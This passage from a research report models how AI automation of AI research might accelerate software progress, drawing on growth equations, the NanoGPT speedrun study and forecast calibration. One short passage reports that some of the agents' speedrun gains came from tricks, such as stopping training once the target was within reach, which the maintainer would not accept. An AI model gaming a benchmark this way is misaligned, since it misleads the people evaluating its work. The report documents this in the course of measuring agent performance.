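Progress slows as the share falls because each gain in A₂ adds less both to the capability of the AI researchers and to A directly. If r is 1.39 for the second process, λ is 1 and research effort rises in proportion to A, overall progress accelerates only while the share is above about 86%. If the share starts at 90%, the acceleration ends after A has risen by 40%, although A can rise tenfold in total before progress stops. If the second process started with 99% of the cost, the acceleration would continue until A had risen about 14-fold.

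Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest early gains where checking an improvement takes few resources, such as in running models more efficiently or prompting them better. Testing new architectures takes more. Assuming that the early spurt will last therefore makes the later feedback from AI to AI research look too strong. The spurt could resume if AI learned to help with new architectures too, so evidence about which components AI is improving would be more useful than a single figure for overall progress.

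### A loop through cheaper inference

Most growth models use one measure of software quality for both training and inference. Cunningham and colleagues separate the two in an appendix, where more capable AI can improve both.

This adds a route back to research. More capable AI finds cheaper ways to run models, the company runs more AI researchers, and they improve training further. To see its size, suppose that 1% better training software speeds up both kinds of research by 0.7%, that 1% cheaper inference speeds up both by 0.4%, and that β is 1 in both cases. The condition for acceleration becomes

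0.7 + (0.4 × 0.7) / (1 − 0.4) = 1.17 > 1

The 0.7 alone would be too weak. However, if cheaper inference speeds up research by only 0.1%, the total is 0.78. Leaving out the loop understates the feedback, but only slightly if extra AI researchers soon run out of useful things to do.

Cunningham and colleagues treat cheaper inference as an extra boost to the main loop, whereas in Tadepalli's model no explosion can last without it. This apparent disagreement arises mostly because the papers consider different periods. Cunningham and colleagues' sum uses today's elasticities, while Tadepalli tracks how they change as AI takes over more tasks and AI labour becomes scarce.

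### The apples within reach

How soon extra AI researchers run out of useful work is the subject of a model by Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*. Possible improvements to an algorithm are apples on a tree. People can reach all of them, given time, while an AI agent picks faster but reaches only the low ones. The share of apples still on the tree is

q e^(−hH − aG) + (1−q) e^(−hH)

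where q is the share within the agent's reach, H and G are spending on humans and agents, and h and a are the rates at which each finds apples. In the following example, agents can reach 30% of the apples and find those ten times as fast per dollar as people do.

| Budget | Share picked by people alone | Share picked by agents alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 10% | 19% |
| $3 million | 26% | 29% |
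| $5 million | 39% | 30% |
| $10 million | 63% | 30% |

People overtake the agents once spending reaches about $3.4 million. A sensible company would switch to people sooner, after spending about $1.35 million on agents, because from then on it would find more apples per extra dollar by paying people. If it doubled the number of agents at that point, the new ones would mostly search branches that other agents had already picked.

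In this model, each new generation of AI causes a one-time jump in research progress, after which progress returns to the human rate until the next generation arrives. In ordinary growth models, better AI permanently raises the pace of research. Cunningham and Shetty expect real progress to look smoother than their model implies, because companies release new AI models often and people also use AI to speed up their own work.

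AI agents could still sustain their own improvement if each round of discoveries made the next generation capable of a larger one. Suppose finding 1% of the possible improvements to AI makes agents capable enough to find another 0.8%. If that ratio holds, each round yields less than the last, and the first 1% leads to only 5% in total. If the first 1% instead leads to another 1.2%, each round yields more than the last. The outcome depends on how many improvements are just beyond the agents' current ability, which nobody has counted.

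The examples Cunningham and Shetty collect fit the metaphor fairly well. Over about two days, AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's agent tried some 700 changes to a small training program and found about 20 that worked, for an 11% improvement. Most were adjustments to settings. The value of such work is hard to state precisely. Cunningham and Shetty estimate in one passage that agents in March 2026 could add the equivalent of about a week of professional work to a well-optimised algorithm, but in another they put it at about a month.

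### Agents and people on the same problem

The best-documented test uses the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible on eight chips. In April, METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors, who had cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43. Muon, a training method that people invented for the contest, cut the time by 21%, and developers later used it in much larger models. Two improvements from AI systems saved about 1% each.

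In July, METR (2026) compared the cost of using agents and people on this problem. It measured the expenditure horizon, the budget at which both achieve the same improvement. Agents improve the result more than people do on budgets below the horizon, and less on budgets above it.

Two prolific contributors told METR how long their records had taken. Their answers, along with an AI system's estimates for the other records, suggested that each 1% improvement took about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR then gave six AI models the record from March 2026, which trains in about 86 seconds, and let each work for up to five days with 32 chips. A run cost up to about $10,000, and experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost in most runs.

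GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The other four models had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a final speed-up of about 1.5%, which would have cost less than $4,000 in human labour. Its $3,300 horizon equals about 22 hours of a contributor's time. People had spent an estimated $250,000 of labour on the whole contest.

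The result depends heavily on the price of human progress, which METR calls highly uncertain:

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Several features of the test probably made the agents look worse than they are. The starting program already included improvements by other agents, so some of the easiest improvements were gone. The contributors' hours leave out much of the thinking and outside research behind their ideas. METR also thinks its agents wasted experiments, though it doubts that fixing this would change the horizon much. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* notes that the study doesn't include the newer models Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5. However, the speedrun's maintainer would have accepted only about 60% of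 Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. Some of the rest came from tricks such as stopping training as soon as the target was within reach.

For the loop through cheaper inference, the breakdown of costs matters as much as the horizon. If experiments take 70% to 90% of the budget, halving the price of running the agents saves only 5% to 15%. Returns to spending also fell quickly, because the best models gained roughly the same amount from each doubling of the budget. Going from $5,000 to $10,000 helped about as much as going from $2,500 to $5,000. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the inference loop is currently weak. The evidence comes from one small problem, with one run for each model, and METR didn't measure what people and agents could do together.

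In METR's human data, however, a 1% improvement took about as many hours of work when training took a minute and a half as when it took three minutes. Taken literally, this result implies that β is close to zero and that r, which is λ/β, is enormous. METR doubts that the pattern would hold over a wider range. The data cover only one doubling of speed, and the hours are rough estimates, so this is weak evidence against the many studies that find ideas getting harder to find.

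### Research judgement

The agents fell short on NanoGPT in large part because they lacked judgement about which ideas deserve attention. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of the program, largely by varying the same few settings. The maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs", and thought they would be less useful for other models than typical human contributions. In one exception, GPT-5.5 studied its own training logs, found that loading data was slowing the run, and rewrote that part of the program. The maintainer liked this change best.

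People aren't reliably good at choosing ideas either. Both contributors METR interviewed said they had spent most of their time on approaches that failed. To help, an AI system only needs better judgement than the people it works with.

Anthropic has some evidence that this is beginning to happen. Cunningham and colleagues report that the company compared its researchers' choices in AI research decisions with Claude's. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025. The win rate doesn't measure how much better the winning choices were, and the advantage may not extend to decisions whose results take months to appear. According to METR, only four of the 18 staff who responded to an Anthropic survey thought Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on its scaffolding.

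Tadepalli's method handles judgement poorly because judgement may take little time. An expert might choose between two research directions in an hour, so the method would count that choice as automated long ago, even if AI still makes it badly. Extra work on other tasks is also a poor substitute for judgement. If people still had to do a tenth of all research tasks, unlimited AI labour could raise research effort 366-fold at a σ of 0.61, but only tenfold if σ were near zero.

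AI systems with better judgement than people would have the opposite effect, and their judgement would help most where chips are scarce. If an AI system chose experiments that succeeded twice as often, the company would get twice as many useful results with the same compute and the same number of AI researchers.

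## Correcting a forecast for missing factors

AI with better judgement can make more progress with the same chips, so an assumption about AI's judgement is also an assumption about how scarce compute will be. Many of the missing factors depend on one another like this. A forecaster who estimates a separate discount for each factor and multiplies them together will usually get the wrong answer, even if each discount is right by itself.

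### Why separate discounts fail

Suppose automation gives a company 100 times as much research labour. The company has only enough experiments to use ten times as much labour as before, and its coordination methods let it use only 20 times as much. The gain is tenfold, because the company runs out of experiments before it reaches the coordination limit. Treating the limits as separate discount factors of 0.1 and 0.2, and multiplying 100 by both, would wrongly give a twofold gain.

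Multiplication also fails when factors are uncertain and correlated. Suppose the feedback strength would be 1.5 without bottlenecks, and each of two possible bottlenecks has a 50% chance of halving it. Either would prevent acceleration. If the bottlenecks are independent, progress has a 25% chance of accelerating. If they always occur together, the chance is 50%. Multiplying by the average discount for each, 0.75, gives a feedback strength of 0.84, which hides the chance of acceleration in both cases. The shortage of experiments and the dependence of good methods on large training runs probably tend to occur together.

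Historical estimates of r already include ordinary duplication and waiting, as described earlier, so discounting for them again would count them twice. AI's own help can also be counted twice. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, corrected an error of this kind in 2026. Its model had treated today's rate of progress as the rate people would achieve without AI. As AI's contribution grew, this would have understated how much effective compute was needed for each observed gain in capability. Combining that underestimate with a projection that included AI's help would have made the forecast date for automated coding too early.

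### A procedure

A forecaster should first decide whether to correct the feedback strength, the doubling time of software quality, or the maximum software quality. The forecaster should also decide at this stage how far ahead to forecast and how to treat chips. The length matters because a feedback loop that takes three years hardly affects an 18-month forecast.

The next step is to put each factor into the equations at the place where it acts. One version has room for most of them:

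(1/A) dA/dt = A^(−β) R^λ

R = min[F(uL, E), P]

L is the number of human researchers, u is how much AI multiplies their output, and E is experimental compute. F is a formula for combining labour and compute, such as the one with an elasticity of substitution. P is the most research effort that current coordination methods can absorb. A missing input belongs inside F. A missing feedback loop makes an input change as AI improves, for example by letting E grow with revenue. A delay makes u depend on the software from some months earlier. A ceiling limits either A or research effort, and P is a ceiling on research effort.

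The forecaster then has to estimate r again, because an input that enters the forecast also belongs in the history. The growth rates of software and effort should come from the same period. Their ratio equals r only if software grows at a steady rate. Rearranging a derivation by Cunningham and colleagues gives the correction for other cases:

r = g_A/g_R + (growth rate of g_A) / (β g_R)

If software quality and research effort are both tripling each year and β is 1, then r is 1 when software's growth rate is constant, but about 1.09 when that rate is rising by 10% a year.

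Finally, a forecaster should vary the uncertain factors together by drawing a value for every factor at once, discarding combinations that contradict known facts, and repeating this many times. The forecaster can then report the share of remaining combinations in which progress accelerates, along with the range of speeds.

### The 15% threshold

The calibration by Cunningham and colleagues is a good case to practise on because it needs few numbers. It multiplies r by the rise in research effort for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and by the number of points gained from better software. Progress accelerates if the product exceeds 1.

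Software quality and research inputs each roughly tripled every year, so r is ln 3 / ln 3, or 1. Comparing models' scores with the compute used to train them gives an elasticity of about 6.5, meaning that a 1% rise in training compute adds 0.065 points. Cunningham and colleagues assume that better software helps equally. The threshold is therefore

1 / (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15

or about 15% more research effort per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from one to the other made its research 15% more productive.

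To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues go back to February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. Estimates of how much AI helped engineers at the time were not clearly above zero. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain in output. Spread over 16 points, this is

ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.087

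or about 9% per point. Dividing the observed figure by the threshold gives a feedback strength of 0.56. Cunningham and Whitfill, in their note for METR, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft.

The paper also gives a formula for checking the 9% without a survey. If a company minimises its costs and divides research spending between AI researchers and other inputs in fixed proportions, a 1% rise in the effective number of AI researchers raises research effort by 1% times their share of that spending. One index point is equivalent to 15% to 30% more AI researchers in logarithmic terms. Even at 30%, the company would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI researchers to reach the threshold. If their share were 10%, research effort would rise by only 1.5% to 3% per point. No AI company publishes this share, but the calculation makes it seem unlikely that the 9%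 is much too low.

### Varying the calibration

None of the following variations appears in the paper. The first row gives the original result.

| Assumptions | Needed per point | Observed per point | Feedback strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15% | 9% | 0.56 |
| Software improves tenfold a year | 7% | 9% | 1.18 |
| Software improves tenfold a year, and labour is half of research effort | 7% | 4% | 0.59 |
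| Research inputs grow fivefold a year | 23% | 9% | 0.38 |
| AI doubles researchers' output instead of quadrupling it | 15% | 4% | 0.28 |

The threefold rate of software progress covers only the main training run. Cunningham and colleagues list two estimates for software progress as a whole, 3.5-fold and tenfold a year. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives a rate of fivefold a year for January 2026. At that rate, the threshold would be about 10%. If everything else stays the same, the calibration implies acceleration once software progress reaches about sevenfold a year, which is well within the range of published estimates.

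But changing the estimate of software progress also requires changing the elasticity. The AI Futures Project puts recent growth in the index at about 15 points a year. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, so at an elasticity of 6.5, threefold annual software progress implies about 17 points a year, which is close to the observed figure, while tenfold progress implies about 25. If software does improve tenfold a year, each improvement must raise the index by less than the calibration assumes, and an elasticity of about 3.9 would fit the observed 15 points. At that elasticity, the threshold rises from 7% to 12%, the feedback strength falls from 1.18 to 0.72, and progress no longer accelerates. However, the lower elasticity might partly reflect software gains that the index misses.

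The third row accounts for the difference between labour and research effort. If labour has half the weight, a fourfold rise in labour doubles research effort, because 4^0.5 is 2. The value of r stays the same, because labour and compute both tripled each year, so any weighting of the two gives the same total growth. A weight of half may be too high, since Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay was around a third of the cost of training models. With a weight of one third, the observed figure falls to about 3%.

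AI researchers could raise the growth of research inputs from threefold to fivefold a year. If the compute that runs them grew 100-fold every six months, as its share of OpenAI's research compute recently did, it would need to make up only about 6% of research spending to do this. However, the 23% threshold is right only if software has had time to respond to the faster growth. If inputs began growing this fast a few months ago and the estimate of software progress dates from 2024, dividing software progress by input growth makes r look too low. Cunningham and colleagues kept their figure for input growth at threefold a year partly for this reason.

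Combining two values each for software progress (threefold or tenfold), labour's weight (all or half) and the gain in output (fourfold or twofold) gives eight cases. Progress accelerates in only one of them, and that case is ruled out if the elasticity has to fit the observed growth of the index. One in eight isn't a probability, since weighting the cases equally would be arbitrary. But the result suggests that the original conclusion is less fragile than changing software progress alone would imply, at least for the period the data cover.

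### Is the fourfold figure right?

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. It comes from employees judging their own output, and there was no comparison group working without AI. People may also use AI for low-value tasks they would otherwise have skipped. If the increase in output includes such tasks, the value of the research has risen less than fourfold.

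Other estimates are lower. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and METR's simpler model assumes 1.33 to 2 times for January 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project uses a median of 2 times for coding. He considered Anthropic's survey, a private estimate of 1.7 times for all AI research labour, and a METR study that found 1.04 to 1.2 times. That study probably underestimated the gain, because people who expected AI to help them a lot were less willing to take part.

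The calculation also combines the gain in output that Anthropic's staff described for Claude Mythos Preview with the 16-point index gain of a different model, Opus 4.8. If Mythos Preview's own gain over 3.7 Sonnet were 18 points, the result would be 7.7% per point, and if it were 14 points, the result would be 9.9%.

An average over more than a year can still be too low for the present. Kokotajlo and his colleagues note that the gain reported in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25 times in September 2025 to four times about seven months later, in spring 2026. At 15 index points a year, that would be about 13% more output per point, just under the original threshold. However, Mythos Preview was well above Anthropic's usual trend. The forecasters' correction for this implies that the seven months contained about a year's worth of ordinary progress, which lowers the figure to about 7%. The surveys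 also differed, since the earlier one covered 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code.

Kokotajlo's own estimates can be turned into a figure for the future. He expects the gain above 1 (the gain minus one) to double every five months. If u is the total gain, and the index rises by 15 points a year, each point raises labour's output by about

11% × (u − 1)/u

This is 5.5% if AI doubles researchers' output and 8.3% if AI quadruples it, and it never exceeds 11% while the trend holds. So even if labour were all of research effort, it would not reach the 15% threshold, but it would pass a 7% threshold once AI tripled researchers' output. In the group's full model, the doubling time shrinks as AI approaches full automation of coding, so the 11% limit would not last.

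### The factors together

The table gives the usual direction of each correction. "Cap" means a limit on the pace of research. The entries for chips, revenue and data are different over months than over years.

| Missing factor | Kind of omission | Whether progress accelerates | How fast | How far | Evidence | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for experiments | Input | Less likely, unless labour can replace it | Slower | May cap the pace | Conflicting estimates from four companies | Include compute in past and future research effort |
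| More informative small experiments | Loop | More likely | Faster | Raises the cap | No measurement | Let useful experiments per chip rise with software quality |
| Limits on parallel work | Ceiling that can rise | Less likely once the limit binds | Slower | Acceleration may end sooner | No measurement | Cap research effort at P, and vary how fast P rises |
| Training runs and safety checks | Delay | Unchanged by a fixed delay | Slower | Little change | Durations known, effects mostly unmeasured | Make AI's help depend on earlier software |
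| Gains that need large training runs | Input | Less likely on fixed chips | Slower once compute stops growing | Less far on fixed chips | Good on direction, weak on size | Estimate r separately at several scales |
| Chip design and codesign | Loop with a delay | Less likely on fixed chips, more likely over years | Little change for months | Further | Case studies and rough estimates | Add chips as a second research sector |
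| Revenue and investment | Loop with a delay | More likely over years | Little change for months | Further | Rough correlations | Let the budget respond to capability |
| Data from users and experts | Input and loop | Less likely if supply lags, more likely over years | Slower at first | Depends on the field | Small experiments and theory | Separate data from algorithms |
| Tasks AI can't do | Input from people | Less likely | Slower | Caps research effort | One estimate, based on 15 tasks | Model the share of tasks AI can do |
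| Gains after the main training run | Missing output | More likely | Faster | Little change | Estimates from 3.5-fold to tenfold a year | Measure progress of the whole system |
| Limits of software on given chips | Ceiling | Unchanged at first | Little change at first | Sets the end point | Expert guesses | Use a very wide range |

A factor can stop acceleration in the long run and still allow very fast progress first. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* includes a version of the formula for labour and compute in which σ, the elasticity of substitution between them, is about 0.83. In that version, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers using today's chips would make software progress only about 30 times as fast. If labour and compute have equal weight, a thousandfold rise in labour makes progress about ten times as fast. A forecaster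 who recorded only that compute would eventually become a bottleneck would miss most of the progress before then.

The size of the correction also depends on the kind of evidence available. No data justify a particular number for limits on parallel work, so a forecaster should report results with and without the limit. The delay from training runs is roughly known, so leaving it out is harder to defend.

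### How existing forecasts handle uncertainty

Davidson and Houlden's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* uses a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws each uncertain parameter from a range many times and records the spread of results. One parameter is the distance to the ceiling on software efficiency. To estimate it, Forethought interviewed people about how AI could become more efficient than the human brain, asked them to guess the size of the gains, and had others review the answers. When readers objected that the range was too narrow, a co-author agreed that the true uncertainty was much greater and that a wider range would give more weight to very dramatic explosions. This concession mainly concerns how far progress could go and does little to settle whether it accelerates in the first place.

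Tadepalli's simulations also vary their inputs together, but they leave out compute for experiments. Taking more draws can't make a simulation's results reflect uncertainty about a factor missing from its equations.

The AI Futures Project combines simulation with adjustments by hand. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecast the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model did, in significant part because it assumed that AI would help less before that point.

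The AI Futures Project's 2026 update uses three methods to estimate how much effective compute it would take to fully automate coding. One extrapolates how much AI speeds up coding, another extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue, and the third uses METR's time horizons. Each forecaster weights the methods, and the model combines the results. All three methods predicted similar dates, which made the group somewhat more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be, because all three methods rely on the same projection of effective compute. If that projection is wrong, all three dates will be wrong in the same direction. The group also admits that it may have chosen parameters that confirmed its existing views, although it tried not to look at the results while choosing them.

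The update simulates the training run of the leading AI system, because a company has to train a system before it can benefit from better software. This change made the takeoff somewhat slower and a very fast takeoff less likely. The takeoff is the period between automated coding and AI that matches top experts at virtually every cognitive task. The procedure recommends this kind of correction because the delay is part of the growth model and can interact with everything else in it.

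The model leaves out several other factors. Eli Lifland thinks that including data in the model would probably push the automation of coding later, so he moves his forecast later. He also forecasts a faster takeoff to allow for AI's contribution to chip research, chip production and the wider economy. Brendan Halstead adjusts the simulated results directly. He represents faster hardware progress by giving each run a randomly chosen limit on takeoff length, which can be two, five or ten years, or no limit. He represents unknown steps that must happen in sequence by giving each run a 25% chance of a minimum takeoff length of six months. He also lowers the model's 70% probability of automated coding by January 2030 to 60%, because the model seems too confident.

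These adjustments are better than leaving the factors out, and Halstead's are specific enough for others to criticise. But drawing the six-month minimum separately from the rest of the simulation makes it equally likely in every run. A long sequence of steps should matter most in runs where the AI workforce grows very quickly, and those may also be the runs where chips improve soonest. Putting both factors into the equations would let their effects vary with the conditions in each run.

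The group's forecasts are now conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible, so they exclude delays from government intervention and deliberate pauses. A forecast of actual dates would have to add those delays.

### What to measure

The rate of software progress is probably the most valuable thing to measure. Changing it alone can change the calibration's conclusion, and it accounts for the largest part of the uncertainty in Tadepalli's simulations. Cunningham and colleagues want companies to disclose how much compute they have used to train models since 2024, including compute for later stages such as reinforcement learning. Outsiders could then compare models' capabilities with the compute used to train them.

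Cunningham and colleagues also ask for data on how research spending is divided among staff, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. If a company minimises costs, an input's share of spending equals the percentage rise in research effort from 1% more of that input. This standard result in economics holds because such a company shifts money between inputs until the last dollar spent on each buys the same amount of research. Even if the company's choices are imperfect, the shares indicate what it believes about the value of each input.

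Data on total research spending would also help, but only with a record of prices, since chips get cheaper quickly and wages do not. Suppose spending triples in a year and the average price of research inputs falls by 20%. Research effort then grows 3.75-fold. If software quality also triples, r is 0.83, but it would appear to be 1 without the price correction.

The paper proposes a randomised trial to measure the gain from better AI. A company could randomly give some researchers a newer model and others an older one, then compare how much progress they make. The difference would give a gain per index point to replace the fourfold survey figure, which depends on people's judgement of their own work. The trial would have to measure finished research, since faster coding may only move the delay to another step.

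Randomised allocations of staff and compute, or the cheaper survey of research managers, could help estimate λ and labour's weight, as well as how easily one input replaces the other. Suppose managers answer that doubling both inputs would make progress 1.6 times as fast, and doubling staff alone 1.2 times. The first answer puts λ at log₂ 1.6, or 0.68. The second puts λ times labour's weight at log₂ 1.2, or 0.26, so labour's weight is about 0.39. Historical data can't separate λ from the other parameters this easily. The managers' answers would still be opinions, so trials with AI agents would have to test them.

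In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill argue that the data and assumptions behind the debate are shakier than most people realise, and that experiments are now the best way to improve the evidence. An experiment can change one input while holding the others fixed, whereas historically staff, compute and software all grew together.

Companies have started to publish some of the data researchers want, mostly about AI's contribution to research. Chan and colleagues cite a September 2026 Anthropic report in which the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. If that work took no human time and AI gave no help with the rest, researchers' output would rise by a factor of only 1.35. AI does help with the rest, so the true gain is probably larger, but we can't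 convert the 26% into a gain in research effort without knowing how much AI helps there.

Company disclosures and filings still don't include the most important numbers for the calibration, a full breakdown of research spending among staff, experiments and AI researchers over several years. Chan and colleagues find that existing reporting laws either don't adequately cover AI used inside companies or don't specify what companies must report. They suggest standard reports to governments and independent auditors, and public funding for outside groups that can check the measurements.
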